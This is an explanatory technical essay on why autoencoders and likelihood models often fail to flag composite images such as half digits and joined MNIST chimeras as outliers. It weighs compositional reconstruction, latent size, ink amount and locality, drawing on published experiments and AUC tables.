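| 10 matching pairs | 10 | 0 of 90 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 18 pairs in two separate groups | 18 | 32 of 82 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 19 pairs in one connected group | 19 | 81 of 81 | none left | 0.05 |

As the training images mix their parts more freely, the error of every invalid combination shrinks, including those the autoencoder still cannot copy exactly. In this noiseless example, every normal image has an error of 0, so a detector could catch an error of 0.05. With real digits, normal images also have nonzero errors, so a detector could easily miss a difference this small.

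Handwritten digits probably resemble the connected case more than the matching one. An 8 and a 9 can have almost the same upper loop, and a 7 and a 9 can have almost the same stem. These shared halves connect one digit's parts to another's, even though every training image is a valid digit.

The errors in the table also depend on the latent dimension. If the training set contains only the matching pairs and the latent dimension is 10, a perfectly trained linear autoencoder can only produce outputs in the ten-dimensional span, so its error on a mismatched image is at least 1. A larger latent dimension removes this guarantee. With a latent dimension of 20, the autoencoder could copy all 100 images without raising its training loss.

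### Unions and joins

Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, describe this problem for any data that fall into several types. They represent each type of normal data by a linear subspace $S_i$, meaning a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent through the origin. Real data form curved surfaces, so the subspaces only approximate them locally. The *union* $\mathcal{U}$ contains every point in at least one subspace. The *join* $\mathcal{V}$ is the span of the union, so it also contains the sums of points from different subspaces.

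For example, suppose a normal two-pixel image has light in the first pixel or the second, but never both. The two subspaces are the horizontal and vertical axes, the union is the cross they form, and the join is the whole plane. The image (1, 1) is at distance 1 from the union and distance 0 from the join.

The union is always part of the join, so no point is further from the join than from the union:

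$$\text{dist}(x, \mathcal{V}) \le \text{dist}(x, \mathcal{U})$$

In the example with 19 training images, each subspace can be the line through the origin and one training image, which contains that image at every brightness. The unseen image $[0|2]$ has a squared distance of 1.5 from the union of these lines and 0 from their join. An autoencoder that could output only points in the union would therefore detect it easily.

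The possible outputs of a linear autoencoder cannot be exactly the union, unless the union and the join are the same. If a linear map produces $u$ from one input and $v$ from another, it produces $u + v$ from the sum of those inputs, and any multiple of $u$ from the same multiple of the first input. Its outputs therefore form a subspace. A subspace that contains all the normal data also contains all their weighted sums, which make up the join. If the map copies every normal point exactly, it copies every point in the join exactly, by the same calculation as for $2b - a$.

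Yamaç and colleagues call the resulting failure *join blindness*. If the autoencoder's possible outputs are exactly the points in the join, and it always returns the one closest to the input, then all normal images and all outliers in the join have zero error. The AUC is then exactly 0.5, with ties counted as half. They also describe the opposite failure, in which an autoencoder with too few latent numbers may keep only the directions that the types of normal data share, and so reconstruct normal images badly too.

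They prove that among all sets of possible outputs that include the normal data, the union keeps outliers furthest away. Reaching it requires a nonlinear network, but nonlinearity alone doesn't guarantee it, because the training loss doesn't account for outliers. As a remedy, they propose push-pull training, which adds a penalty for copying altered images.

Some nonlinear decoders copy unseen combinations by design. An additive decoder, for instance, draws each part with a separate function and adds the results:

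$$D(z) = D_{\text{top}}(z_{\text{top}}) + D_{\text{bottom}}(z_{\text{bottom}})$$

Both functions can be as nonlinear as necessary and, once they have learned their parts, still draw any top with any bottom. *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (2023) shows in theory and in experiments that such decoders can generate reasonable images of combinations absent from training. So nonlinearity can prevent this only if it links the parts.

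Yamaç and colleagues looked for join blindness in a convolutional autoencoder with nine latent numbers, trained on the digits 4, 5 and 7. The reconstruction error was large for the digit 8 and small for the 1. They conclude that the 8 is mostly outside the join, and that the 1 is inside the join but outside the union. A second autoencoder, trained with push-pull on the latent vectors of the first, had a large error on the 1 and tended to turn it into a 7. This fits their account, but they infer the 1's location from its errors. Its low error in the first autoencoder may again be due only to how little ink it has.

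The span of all the MNIST training digits is probably too large to explain which outliers a real autoencoder copies. MNIST has far more training images than pixels, and weighted sums of those images can probably match almost any picture in the part of the frame where people write, including most of a shirt. Yet Yoon and colleagues' autoencoder fails to copy a shirt. Its latent vector has far fewer numbers than the 784 pixels in an image, so it can output only a small part of the span, and that part evidently includes good copies of half digits.

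## Why do trained networks handle images part by part?

A linear autoencoder copies unseen combinations because the sum of any two of its outputs is also a possible output. Real autoencoders are nonlinear, so their part-by-part copying needs another explanation. The two main candidates are that convolutional layers process small patches the same way wherever they occur in an image, and that a long latent vector has room to describe each part with its own numbers. There is evidence for both, but Yoon and colleagues didn't test either on half digits or chimeras, so it's uncertain how much each contributes there.

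### Local filters and a pixel-by-pixel loss

The first convolutional layer of Yoon and colleagues' MNIST encoder slides 32 filters of 3 by 3 pixels over the image. At each position, a filter multiplies the nine pixels under it by nine weights, then sums the results and adds a constant. The weights are the same everywhere, so a filter that responds to the end of a stroke at the top of a 3 responds just as strongly to the same shape at the bottom of a 7. The layer has only 32 × (9 + 1) = 320 adjustable numbers, and none of them can encode which digit tops belong with which bottoms.

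Later layers combine these responses over larger areas. Pooling shrinks the grid by keeping only the largest value in each 2 by 2 block. After four convolutional layers and two rounds of pooling, each number in the grid depends on a patch of 16 by 16 pixels. The fifth layer combines a 4 by 4 block of these numbers, which together cover the whole image. The decoder turns the latent vector into a 4 by 4 grid and then enlarges the grid with small filters, so one cell can affect an area more than 20 pixels wide. The network can therefore relate the top of a digit to its bottom, but mostly in the few layers closest to the latent vector.

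The training loss does little to encourage a network to learn how the parts of an image go together, because it only adds up the squared errors of single pixels and has no term that compares one pixel with another. For a given latent vector, the best value for each pixel is its average over the training images with that vector. If two pixels in those images are both black half the time and both white the other half, the best copy makes both mid-grey. The best copy is the same if the two pixels always have opposite colours and each is black half the time, even though the rule connecting them is reversed.

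Rules between pixels matter for the encoder. If two pixels always match, one latent number can encode both, so a network with few latent numbers can lower its loss by using the rule. A network with plenty of latent numbers can encode the two pixels separately without increasing its loss.

### Mosaics of training patches

Diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, provide the clearest evidence that locality alone can produce invalid combinations. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) derives what a purely local diffusion model should produce and compares this with the output of trained networks.

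They start with a network that has no restrictions. Its task is to estimate the original image from a noisy version $y$ with the smallest possible mean squared error. For a finite training set, the best estimate is a weighted average of the training images. Leaving out a scaling factor, it is

$$\hat{x} = \sum_i w_i\, x_i, \qquad w_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\|y - x_i\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise level and the weights sum to one. The closer $y$ is to a training image, the larger that image's weight. The next step then moves $y$ closer still, which raises the weight again. The process ends at a single training image, so a perfectly trained network without restrictions could only reproduce its training set.

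The next step in the theory is to let each output pixel depend only on a small square patch around it. The best estimate has the same form, but each weight now compares the noisy patch around pixel $p$ with the training patch in the same place:

$$\hat{x}(p) = \sum_i w_i(p)\, x_i(p), \qquad w_i(p) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\|y_{\text{patch}(p)} - x_{i,\text{patch}(p)}\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Each pixel has its own set of weights, so distant pixels can follow different training images. If the network also uses the same filters everywhere, a patch can follow a training patch from any position. The exception is near the border, where the padding convolutional networks usually add around an image gives some information about location.

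Kamb and Ganguli prove that if this process converges, each pixel of the finished image equals the centre pixel of the training patch most similar to the patch around that pixel. The image is then a mosaic of training patches that fit together locally.

The paper's simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white, and patches of 3 by 3 pixels. The local network can produce any image in which every pixel has the majority colour of its own patch. For instance, the upper half can be black and the lower half white, because a black pixel next to the boundary has six black pixels in its patch and only three white ones. A single white pixel on a black background is impossible, since eight of the nine pixels in its patch are black. The best unrestricted network would produce only the two training images.

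To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli trained two standard types of convolutional network, ResNets and U-Nets, on four sets of small images. They started the theory and each network from the same noise and compared the resulting images one by one. They fitted only the patch size at each step to the trained networks. They measured agreement by $r^2$, where 1 is perfect. For the better-matching type of network, the median was 0.94 on MNIST, 0.96 on CelebA (photographs of faces) and at least 0.90 on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10.

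The patches shrink as the noise disappears, to less than about 5 pixels across in the late steps, so regions more than a few pixels apart then develop independently. The trained networks sometimes drew trousers with three legs, and the theory produced the same mistakes from the same noise. This happens because each leg looks normal on its own and no patch is large enough to contain all three.

A chimera would be equally hard to recognise from small patches. A window 5 pixels high can't contain ink from both sides of a blank band 6 pixels high, so a network restricted to such windows couldn't detect whether the two parts belong together. A shirt has large grey areas unlike most patches of digits, which may be why the autoencoder fails to copy it.

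The encoder that Yoon and colleagues used isn't restricted to small windows, but neither were Kamb and Ganguli's U-Nets. Each pixel of a U-Net's output can depend on the entire image, yet the local theory predicted the U-Nets' MNIST images with a median $r^2$ of 0.89, so trained networks evidently don't always make much use of the distant pixels available to them.

Self-attention layers, which directly connect distant parts of an image, weaken a network's tendency to handle images part by part but don't remove it. The local theory fits networks with these layers less closely. For one such network trained on CIFAR-10, it had a median $r^2$ of 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the theory of the unrestricted network. The network often seemed to turn the mosaic predicted by the local theory into a more coherent object.

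There are good reasons not to apply the theory directly to autoencoders. It describes networks that remove noise, and it has no equivalent of the single latent vector that the whole image must pass through. Even for diffusion models, locality is not a complete explanation. Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, trained several versions of a U-Net on the same 1,000 faces:

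| Version of the U-Net | Images it generated |
|---|---|
| Four pooling layers (larger patches) | Mostly copies of training faces |
| Three pooling layers (standard) | Fairly realistic new faces |
| Two pooling layers (smaller patches) | Highly distorted faces |
| Standard, with fewer filters | Faces without sharp detail |
| Standard, with opposite edges of the image joined | Images that ignored location |

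The last two versions have the same patch size as the standard one, so patch size can't explain the differences between them. Levine and Weiss attribute to Lukoianov and colleagues the view that the statistics of the data are responsible. They reject this view too, because all five networks had the same data. They conclude that the result depends on how well the architecture suits the data.

Levine and Weiss then tried fully connected networks, which have no local filters. With 1,000 units in the hidden layer, as many as there were training images, the network reproduced the training faces. With 500 or 100 units, it generated new faces. A network can therefore generate new images without local filters, and the size of its hidden layer affects whether it does.

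### What a longer latent vector adds

Yoon and colleagues suspect that the cause is a code in which many latent numbers jointly describe each image. In such a code, called a *distributed representation*, each number also helps to describe many images. If every latent number were either 0 or 1, 20 of them could encode $2^{20}$ items, about a million, as a distributed code, but only 20 items if each number stood for one item. Most of the million codes would never occur in training, yet the decoder turns every one of them into some image. If one group of numbers describes the top of a digit and another group the bottom, many of the unused codes describe unseen combinations of familiar parts.

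A two-pixel example shows why extra latent numbers can worsen detection. One pixel stands for the top of an image and the other for the bottom. In every normal image, their brightness differs by exactly 0.1, and either pixel can be the brighter one.

- With one latent number, a simple autoencoder encodes the average and gives both pixels that value. In a normal image each pixel is off by 0.05, so the error is 2 × 0.0025 = 0.005. The outlier (0.2, 0.8) has average 0.5, so each pixel is off by 0.3 and the error is 2 × 0.09 = 0.18.
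- With two latent numbers, the autoencoder can encode each pixel separately, and both errors are 0.

The second number improves the copies of normal images by only 0.005 but removes the entire 0.18 that made the outlier easy to detect. Training would still favour it, because the loss is computed only on normal images.

To look for this effect in real networks, Yoon and colleagues trained plain autoencoders without 9s, varied the latent dimension, and measured how well reconstruction error detected the 9s:

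| Latent dimension | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC for held-out 9s | 0.626 | 0.748 | 0.825 | 0.614 | 0.525 | 0.506 | 0.546 | 0.556 |

Detection is best with 8 latent numbers and close to chance with 32 or more. The AUC is also low with 2, but probably for a different reason. A network with only 2 latent numbers copies even normal digits badly, so a large error on a 9 doesn't stand out. Yoon and colleagues report that the networks copied 9s well only when the latent dimension was large.

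This is good evidence that a long latent vector helps an autoencoder copy an unfamiliar digit. It is weaker evidence for a distributed code of parts, because a longer vector also lets the network store more detail of every kind. A test that separates the two explanations would compare codes of equal length, some with separate groups of numbers for separate parts and some without. A simpler check would be to change a few latent numbers and see whether only one part of the digit changes, but the paper reports no such test. A long vector also doesn't make poor detection inevitable, since the paper's modified autoencoder does best on 9s with 32 latent numbers.

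The sweep suggests that the plain autoencoder's AUC of 0.537 on 9s in the hold-out test depended heavily on the latent dimension. That test used dimensions chosen by how well each network detected plain grey images. With a dimension of 8, the AUC would probably have been about 0.8. A plain autoencoder can therefore do better than 0.537, but users who don't know what their outliers will look like can't choose the dimension that detects them best. There is no such sweep for half digits, so their AUC of 0.523 might also depend heavily on the dimension.

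Tonnaer made an independent comparison in a thesis, using 2 and 32 latent dimensions and treating each digit in turn as the anomaly:

| Anomalous digit | AUC, 2 dimensions | AUC, 32 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 7 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 9 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

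The smaller latent space gave better detection for every digit except 4, with an average AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.72 for the larger one. The two results for 9s are close to those of Yoon and colleagues at the same dimensions. Two settings are too few to confirm that detection peaks somewhere between them.

Tonnaer conjectures that the 32-dimensional model has too much capacity, so it also learns to represent and reconstruct the missing digit. This explanation doesn't involve parts, and it fits the results as well as one that does.

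The digit 1 changes most, from 0.73 to 0.09. If 1s had low scores only because they contain little ink, they should have low scores at both dimensions. The network also seems to need enough latent numbers to draw a lone stroke when no training image consists of one.

### When a decoder can draw unseen combinations

Neither local filters nor a long latent vector guarantees that a network will handle new combinations correctly. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, looked for conditions that do. They assume that a process of the following form generates the images:

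$$f(z) = C\big(\varphi_1(z_1), \dots, \varphi_K(z_K)\big)$$

Each function $\varphi_k$ generates one component of the image from its own latent numbers $z_k$, and $C$ combines the components. If $C$ adds them, the decoder is additive, but $C$ can also place one object in front of another.

They prove that a decoder with the same $C$ that fits the training images perfectly will also draw every new combination correctly, if the training data meet two main conditions. First, every version of each component must occur somewhere in training. Second, the components must occur in enough different combinations to reveal each one completely. For example, if a square always covers the left side of a circle, no training image shows that side, so the decoder can't learn to draw it.

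They tested this with pictures of two simple shapes, giving each decoder the true position, shape, size and colour of both. They scored the drawings by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect drawings, 0 for a decoder that always draws the average image, and negative for anything worse.

| Training images | Decoder | $R^2$ over all combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Random combinations of all kinds | Ordinary | 0.931 |
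| One shape varies while the other stays almost fixed | Ordinary | −0.500 |
| One shape varies while the other stays almost fixed | Compositional | 0.951 |
| The same, but with some positions never shown | Compositional | 0.895 |
| Both shapes always so similar that they overlap heavily | Compositional | 0.589 |

The ordinary decoder did well at drawing the kinds of combinations it had trained on, with an $R^2$ of 0.948, but failed on the others. Drawing components separately fixed this. The bottom two rows show cases that each violate one of the conditions. When some positions were missing, the average fell only a little, but the errors were concentrated at those positions. When shapes overlapped heavily, parts of the shape at the back were never visible.

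The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Another version, whose decoder also output a transparency value for each pixel, could not meet the second condition but still reached 0.979.

Handwritten digits plausibly meet the first condition for chimeras, because the strokes on both sides of the band are ordinary digit strokes, but they clearly don't meet it for shirts. The theorem doesn't apply directly to the autoencoder that Yoon and colleagues tested, though, because that autoencoder has no separate function for each part and receives no description of the parts.

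*Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* comes closer to that situation, because its networks must learn their own latent numbers from the images. The theory concerns an additive decoder that reconstructs the training images perfectly. Each group of latent numbers describes one part if the drawing functions are sufficiently nonlinear, different parts always produce different drawings, and the training combinations form one connected region. The last condition resembles the one in the linear example, where the links between tops and bottoms had to form a single network. The decoder can then draw the parts it has learned in any combination.

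In the matching experiment, two balls moved up and down, but the training images never showed both in the upper half. Unlike an ordinary decoder, the additive decoder could produce images with both balls there. The ordinary autoencoder also reconstructed such images much less accurately than the additive one, even though its encoder received them as input.

According to the paper, some new combinations may not be reasonable images. This is a minor drawback for generating pictures but the main problem for outlier detection, because a decoder that can draw every combination of familiar parts can also draw the invalid ones.

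### Why copying is easier than drawing from labels

Ordinary decoders fail on new combinations, which seems to contradict the good copies of half digits and chimeras. The contradiction looks even sharper in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, where Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained decoders to draw a blurred dot at given coordinates $(x, y)$. The training images left out every dot in a central square, but each $x$ and each $y$ from the square did occur in training, paired with a value outside it.

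For coordinates inside the square, the networks typically drew several dots instead of one. These drawings looked roughly like training images with the right $x$ overlaid on training images with the right $y$. The failure occurred with several encodings of the coordinates, and fully connected networks behaved similarly. The input represented $x$ and $y$ separately, but the later layers mixed them.

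Liang and colleagues found two remedies. One was to give each coordinate its own image-sized pattern inside the network and add a penalty that kept those patterns simple. The other was to add training images of vertical and horizontal stripes, each showing a single coordinate. With the stripes, the number of training examples needed for images of $N$ by $N$ pixels grew in proportion to $N$, compared with roughly $N^3$ for dots alone. In MNIST, the digit 1 is roughly comparable to a stripe because it is a single stroke. Leaving the 1s out of training might therefore make half digits harder to copy, but nobody seems to have tried it.

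Copying is an easier task than drawing from labels because the encoder receives the target image. Suppose $z^*$ is the latent vector that correctly describes an unseen image $x$. When drawing from labels, the decoder has to produce $x$ from $z^*$ and nothing else. When copying, any latent vector that leads to $x$ will do, and the smallest error that the decoder allows is

$$\min_z \|x - D(z)\|^2 \le \|x - D(z^*)\|^2$$

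The encoder may not find the best latent vector for an outlier, since it never trained on one. But its filters respond to familiar strokes as usual, so the vector it produces may be close enough to the best one for a good reconstruction.

The decoders' failed drawings included pictures with several dots, although every training image has exactly one. An autoencoder with the same decoder could copy such a picture if its encoder produced the right latent vector. This is an inference, because Liang and colleagues tested their decoders without encoders. If it is correct, a network can copy invalid combinations well even when it is bad at drawing the combination that the labels describe.

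Receiving an image as input doesn't always enable a network to reproduce it. In the experiment with the two balls, the ordinary autoencoder made bad copies of images with both balls high. It had only two latent numbers for the two heights, so it had none to spare for describing unfamiliar images in another way. The held-out 9s fit this pattern, since the autoencoders copied them well only with many more latent numbers.

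## Is composition the cause, or would something simpler explain the results?

Composition is the best available explanation for why the network copies joined digits well. But the very low errors on 1s, and probably some of the weak detection of half digits, are due more to how little ink these images contain. The joined digits also contain a blank band, so the network may be reacting to the cut strokes rather than to the wrong combination.

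### How much error the whole image adds

An autoencoder that copied each half independently would give joined digits an AUC of about 0.5 and half digits a much lower one. The measured values are 0.761 and 0.523. We can put the difference into an extra term that depends on both halves:

$$l(u, v) = l_{\text{top}}(u) + l_{\text{bottom}}(v) + h(u, v)$$

Here $h$ includes everything the separate halves don't explain, such as a wrong combination, a missing half, a band or a cut stroke.

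An AUC doesn't give the size of $h$ directly, but it allows a rough estimate if the logarithms of the errors again follow bell curves of equal width. With an AUC of 0.761, the typical chimera's log error is then one standard deviation above the typical normal digit's, so its error is higher than that of about 84% of normal digits. With an AUC of 0.523, the typical half digit's error is almost the same as the typical whole digit's.

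But a half digit has only about half as much to copy. Suppose a typical whole digit has an error of 4. Strict part-by-part copying would give half digits an error of about 2, but the measured AUC implies about 4. The network must therefore copy the remaining half about twice as badly as usual, or draw faint strokes where the image should be black. Half digits are the hardest of these outliers to detect, but they do cause extra error, just enough to offset having less to copy.

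Some of this reaction may come from the cuts. A pen stroke usually ends in a soft, rounded tip, while a cut leaves a flat edge that the network has rarely seen. A half digit has cuts along one row and a chimera along two, so if cuts were the whole story, $h$ should be about twice as large for chimeras. Whether it is depends on how widely the errors vary among normal digits:

| Assumed standard deviation of the log error | $h$ for half digits | $h$ for chimeras |
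|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.7 | 2.2 | 4.1 |

The second row fits the cuts well, unlike the first. Yoon and colleagues report no such spread for this test, so we can't settle the matter from the AUCs.

### Less ink, less error

Composition can explain why the error on an unfamiliar image falls to the level of familiar ones, but not why it would fall lower. If an autoencoder reconstructs a held-out digit from familiar parts with the usual error for those parts, the AUC should be about 0.5. The AUC for held-out 1s is 0.131, so something else must make 1s easier to reconstruct than the average training digit.

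The amount of ink in each image is the obvious candidate for a simpler explanation. In *Morpho-MNIST*, Castro, Tan and colleagues (2019) developed a way to measure the shapes of MNIST digits. They enlarge each digit, thin it to a skeleton, and take the skeleton's length as the length of the pen stroke. The 1s are much narrower than other digits and have shorter strokes.

The ink explanation extends beyond the 1s. Yoon and colleagues suspect recombination most for 1, 4, 7 and 9, which are also the four digits with the least ink on average in MNIST.

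Zhou (2022), in *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, gives a mathematical version of this explanation. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. As long as no unit switches on or off, such a network computes a linear function plus a constant, $f(x) = \Gamma x + B$. Its error then has an upper limit:

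$$\|x - f(x)\| \le \|I - \Gamma\|\,\|x\| + \|B\|$$

The limit on reconstruction error gets smaller as the size of the input, $\|x\|$, gets smaller. In the extreme case, a network without bias terms reconstructs an all-black image ($x = 0$) perfectly, whatever it was trained on.

Zhou's own autoencoders reconstruct the internal activations of an image classifier, which tend to be weaker for unfamiliar images. When the normal data were small photographs from 100 classes, the ordinary reconstruction error had an AUC of only 0.075 on one set of outliers, cropped pictures of scenes. Dividing the error by the magnitude of the input activations raised the AUC to 0.981, so weak activations were clearly the main problem in that case.

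For raw images, the size of the input roughly measures the amount of ink, so the same correction might help detect half digits. Suppose a whole digit and a half digit both have a squared error of 4, but their squared sizes are 100 and 50. Dividing the error by the squared size gives 0.04 for the whole digit and 0.08 for the half digit, so the half digit now has the higher score. Nobody seems to have tried this on HalfMNIST. It would probably cause more false alarms on normal 1s, which also have little ink.

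The correction should make much less difference for chimeras, because their amount of ink is closer to that of normal digits. The amount of ink also only limits how large the error can be, and doesn't explain why the error is so small. If the network turned a chimera into an ordinary 3, the error would be large despite the normal amount of ink. Familiar parts do explain why the network gets most of the strokes right. The amount of ink also doesn't explain why, in Tonnaer's comparison, held-out 1s were so much harder to detect with 32 latent numbers than with 2.

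Castro and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 10 latent numbers on digits with strokes thinner than 3 pixels. The reconstruction error rose with stroke thickness, and using it to detect the thicker digits gave an AUC of 0.85. Thick strokes were unfamiliar, but they also contained more ink, and either could have raised the error. The copies of thick digits were consistently thinner than the originals, so the network did pull them towards its training data to some extent.

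### Copying everything

An autoencoder might also fail because it has learned to copy any input. Bouman and Heskes credit this explanation, called the "identical shortcut", to You and colleagues, among others. They add that Cai and colleagues have since shown how a small enough latent space avoids the problem.

The shortcut can't explain the MNIST results, since the autoencoder fails on clothing and noise. Agarwala, Dees and Lowman (2022) provide independent evidence in *Geometric instability of out of distribution data across autoencoder architecture*. They trained fully connected autoencoders on MNIST with up to 19 latent dimensions, then gave them images of random pixels drawn from ten distributions. With few latent dimensions, the networks often turned the noise into something like an MNIST digit. With more, they produced shapes resembling written characters. The shape depended on the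 number of latent dimensions and on the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights.

These networks add pen strokes to their reconstructions even when the input has none, so they aren't simply copying everything. They could still be copying any arrangement of pen strokes, familiar or not. But the AUC of 0.885 for Omniglot characters means that the networks usually copy these unfamiliar characters worse than digits, although the paper shows one that was copied well. So the shapes of the strokes seem to matter, unless Omniglot characters produce larger errors simply because they have more ink, which seems unlikely for thin line drawings.

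An autoencoder can also copy too much or too little. Bercea, Rueckert and Schnabel (2022), in *What do we learn?*, tested whether autoencoders could turn lung images with disease into healthy-looking ones. The networks either reproduced the abnormal patterns or made blurred or misaligned copies. A network that makes blurred or misaligned copies isn't reproducing everything, but its errors are still a poor guide to disease.

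### Filling the gap between clusters

Normal data often fall into separate clusters, and an autoencoder may also reconstruct inputs that lie between them. Yoon and colleagues demonstrate this with normal points in two separate patches of a plane and an autoencoder with one latent number. As that number changes smoothly, the decoder's output traces a continuous curve. The curve has to cross the gap to reach both patches, and outliers near the crossing have smaller reconstruction errors than some normal points.

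The same thing can happen with digits. In their autoencoder for 0s and 1s, Bouman and Heskes found a small area of very low error where the two classes meet in the latent space. They decoded a point from this area and got an image that mixes features of a 0 and a 1. Its error was 0.022, while the lowest error for any training digit was 1.61.

A chimera's upper part comes entirely from one digit and its lower part entirely from another, whereas a blend would usually have traces of both everywhere. No weighted average of whole digits produces a chimera, because of the blank band. The convex hull argument doesn't rule out interpolation along a curved path through the latent space, which might still pass through something similar. But saying that a chimera lies somewhere between the digits is too vague to predict that the network will copy it well. That prediction also requires assuming that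 the network can change the top of an image without changing the bottom, which is the composition hypothesis.

### Extrapolating beyond the data

Bouman and Heskes also prove that an outlier can be arbitrarily far from all the training data and have a reconstruction error of zero. Principal component analysis, like a linear autoencoder, reconstructs every point in the span of the directions it keeps exactly. Their proof takes a point at the edge of the training data's projection onto that span and moves it outwards within the span. Its distance to every training point can grow without limit, while its error stays at zero. Adding constants to the layers of a linear autoencoder doesn't prevent this, because it only moves the centre of the projection to the average of the data.

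ReLU networks can behave like this too. As inputs move far enough from the data in one direction, units stop switching on or off, so the network becomes linear there. Bouman and Heskes trained small networks on 100 points from a single round cluster and found a region well outside the cluster where the error was lower than in much of the cluster. Networks with sigmoid units, whose output levels off for very large or very small inputs, were less prone to reconstructing distant points well, but they still reconstructed some points between clusters well.

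Runaway extrapolation of this sort is unlikely to explain the results for half digits and chimeras. Their pixels have the same range of brightness as those of normal digits, and two images of 784 pixels between 0 and 1 can be at most 28 units apart. A milder form of extrapolation is still possible, in which the network adds and subtracts what it has learned from different training images. The network in the linear example with ten tops and ten bottoms copied unseen combinations this way, so composition may work by extrapolation.

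Bouman and Heskes mapped the errors of their autoencoder for 4s, 5s and 7s by decoding a grid of latent points into images, feeding each image back in and measuring its error. They found very low errors in one area outside the normal data. The image they decoded from that area is not a digit, but its error was 0.014, while the lowest error for any training digit was 8.47. These errors must be totals over all pixels, because an average squared error can't exceed 1 when every pixel is between 0 and 1.

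With only two latent numbers, the network can't copy every image, so the experiment is good evidence that the identical shortcut isn't necessary for failure. But the gap between 0.014 and 8.47 is less impressive than it looks, because the decoder generated the non-digit, and the error is zero if the encoder recovers the latent point that produced the image. Real digits have wobbles and variations in thickness that two numbers can't capture. An ordinary 4 produced by the same decoder might also have a much lower error than any real 4.

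According to Bouman and Heskes, the non-digit shares some features with the training digits without resembling any one of them. This fits composition, but a decoder trained only on 4s, 5s and 7s would probably produce their strokes whatever caused the failure. The effect also depended on the random seed and on which digits counted as normal, and regions of low error sometimes disappeared after one pass through the training data and came back after the next.

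### What other models make of composite digits

Yoon and colleagues tested three models on the same outliers. These models score an image by its probability density, or *likelihood*, instead of by reconstruction error. PixelCNN++ predicts each pixel from the earlier ones and multiplies the probabilities. Glow is a *normalizing flow*, which uses reversible steps to convert an image into random-looking numbers and computes the density from them. The third is a feed-forward energy model, a network that takes the whole image and outputs one number, the energy. Training lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of images the model generates.

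| Model | Half digits | Joined digits | Plain grey | Held-out digits (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.523 | 0.761 | 0.934 | 0.677 |
| PixelCNN++ | 0.154 | 0.334 | 0.982 | 0.545 |
| Glow | 0.948 | 0.445 | 1.00 | 0.505 |
| Energy model | 0.986 | 0.948 | 1.00 | 0.672 |

PixelCNN++ scores most half digits as more normal than real digits, as one would expect when the score is a sum over pixels. Suppose, for illustration, that each pixel near a stroke adds 3 bits and each background pixel adds 0.1. A digit with 150 pixels near its strokes totals about 513 bits, and half of it totals about 296. Even if the sudden end of the strokes adds 100 bits, the half digit's total is about 396, still well below the whole digit's.

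In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) argue that this bias towards simple images is general. They trained models on CIFAR-10 photographs and found that plain-coloured images had the highest likelihoods and random noise the lowest. When they simplified the noise by averaging it over larger and larger blocks, its likelihood rose at each step. Across their datasets, the correlation between likelihood and compressed file size was below −0.9. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) extends this finding to diffusion models.

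Serrà and colleagues correct for the bias by subtracting the compressed size $L(x)$, in bits per dimension, from the negative log-likelihood:

$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x)$$

For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, this correction raised the AUC on house numbers from 0.083 to 0.950. It helped less when the outliers were about as complex as the normal images. On a similar collection of photographs with 100 other classes, the AUC rose only from 0.582 to 0.736. By the same logic, the correction should help more with half digits than with chimeras.

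Autoencoders have this bias on photographs as well. Yoon and colleagues' plain autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUC of 0.006 on plain grey images and 0.175 on house numbers. On MNIST, however, the AUC for plain grey images was 0.934, even though they are about as simple as images can be. Images that compress well are evidently not always easy for an MNIST autoencoder to reconstruct. A mid-grey image takes almost no space in a file, but no training digit contains large areas of grey. Smooth areas such as sky are common in photographs, so the CIFAR-10 autoencoder's low error on grey images could come from familiar parts as much as from simplicity.

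Complexity doesn't explain Glow's results on composite digits either, since Glow detects half digits well and chimeras badly. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, studied flows to find the source of such failures. Each layer of these flows hides some of the values and predicts them from the rest, and accurate predictions raise the likelihood. In the usual arrangement, a hidden pixel has visible neighbours. A flow trained on clothing could therefore predict the hidden pixels of a handwritten digit, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar in both kinds of image.

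They also built a flow whose layers alternately hid the bottom and top halves of the image. The first layer predicted the bottom half badly, as expected, but the second and third layers predicted their hidden halves almost perfectly, even for digits. The network was trained on clothing, so it couldn't have learned what the other half of a digit looks like. Instead, the first layer had stored information about the top half in the bottom half, where the second layer could use it. Predicting one half well from the other therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned which halves belong together.

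Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know*, found something similar in variational autoencoders, which encode an image as a range of possible latent vectors. They trained one model with several levels of latent variables on clothing and another on digits. Given the same images, the early layers of the two models responded similarly, and the later layers less so. The clothing model also copied digits surprisingly well. When they replaced its lowest latent variables with ones the model predicted from the higher levels, the copies of digits began to look like clothing.

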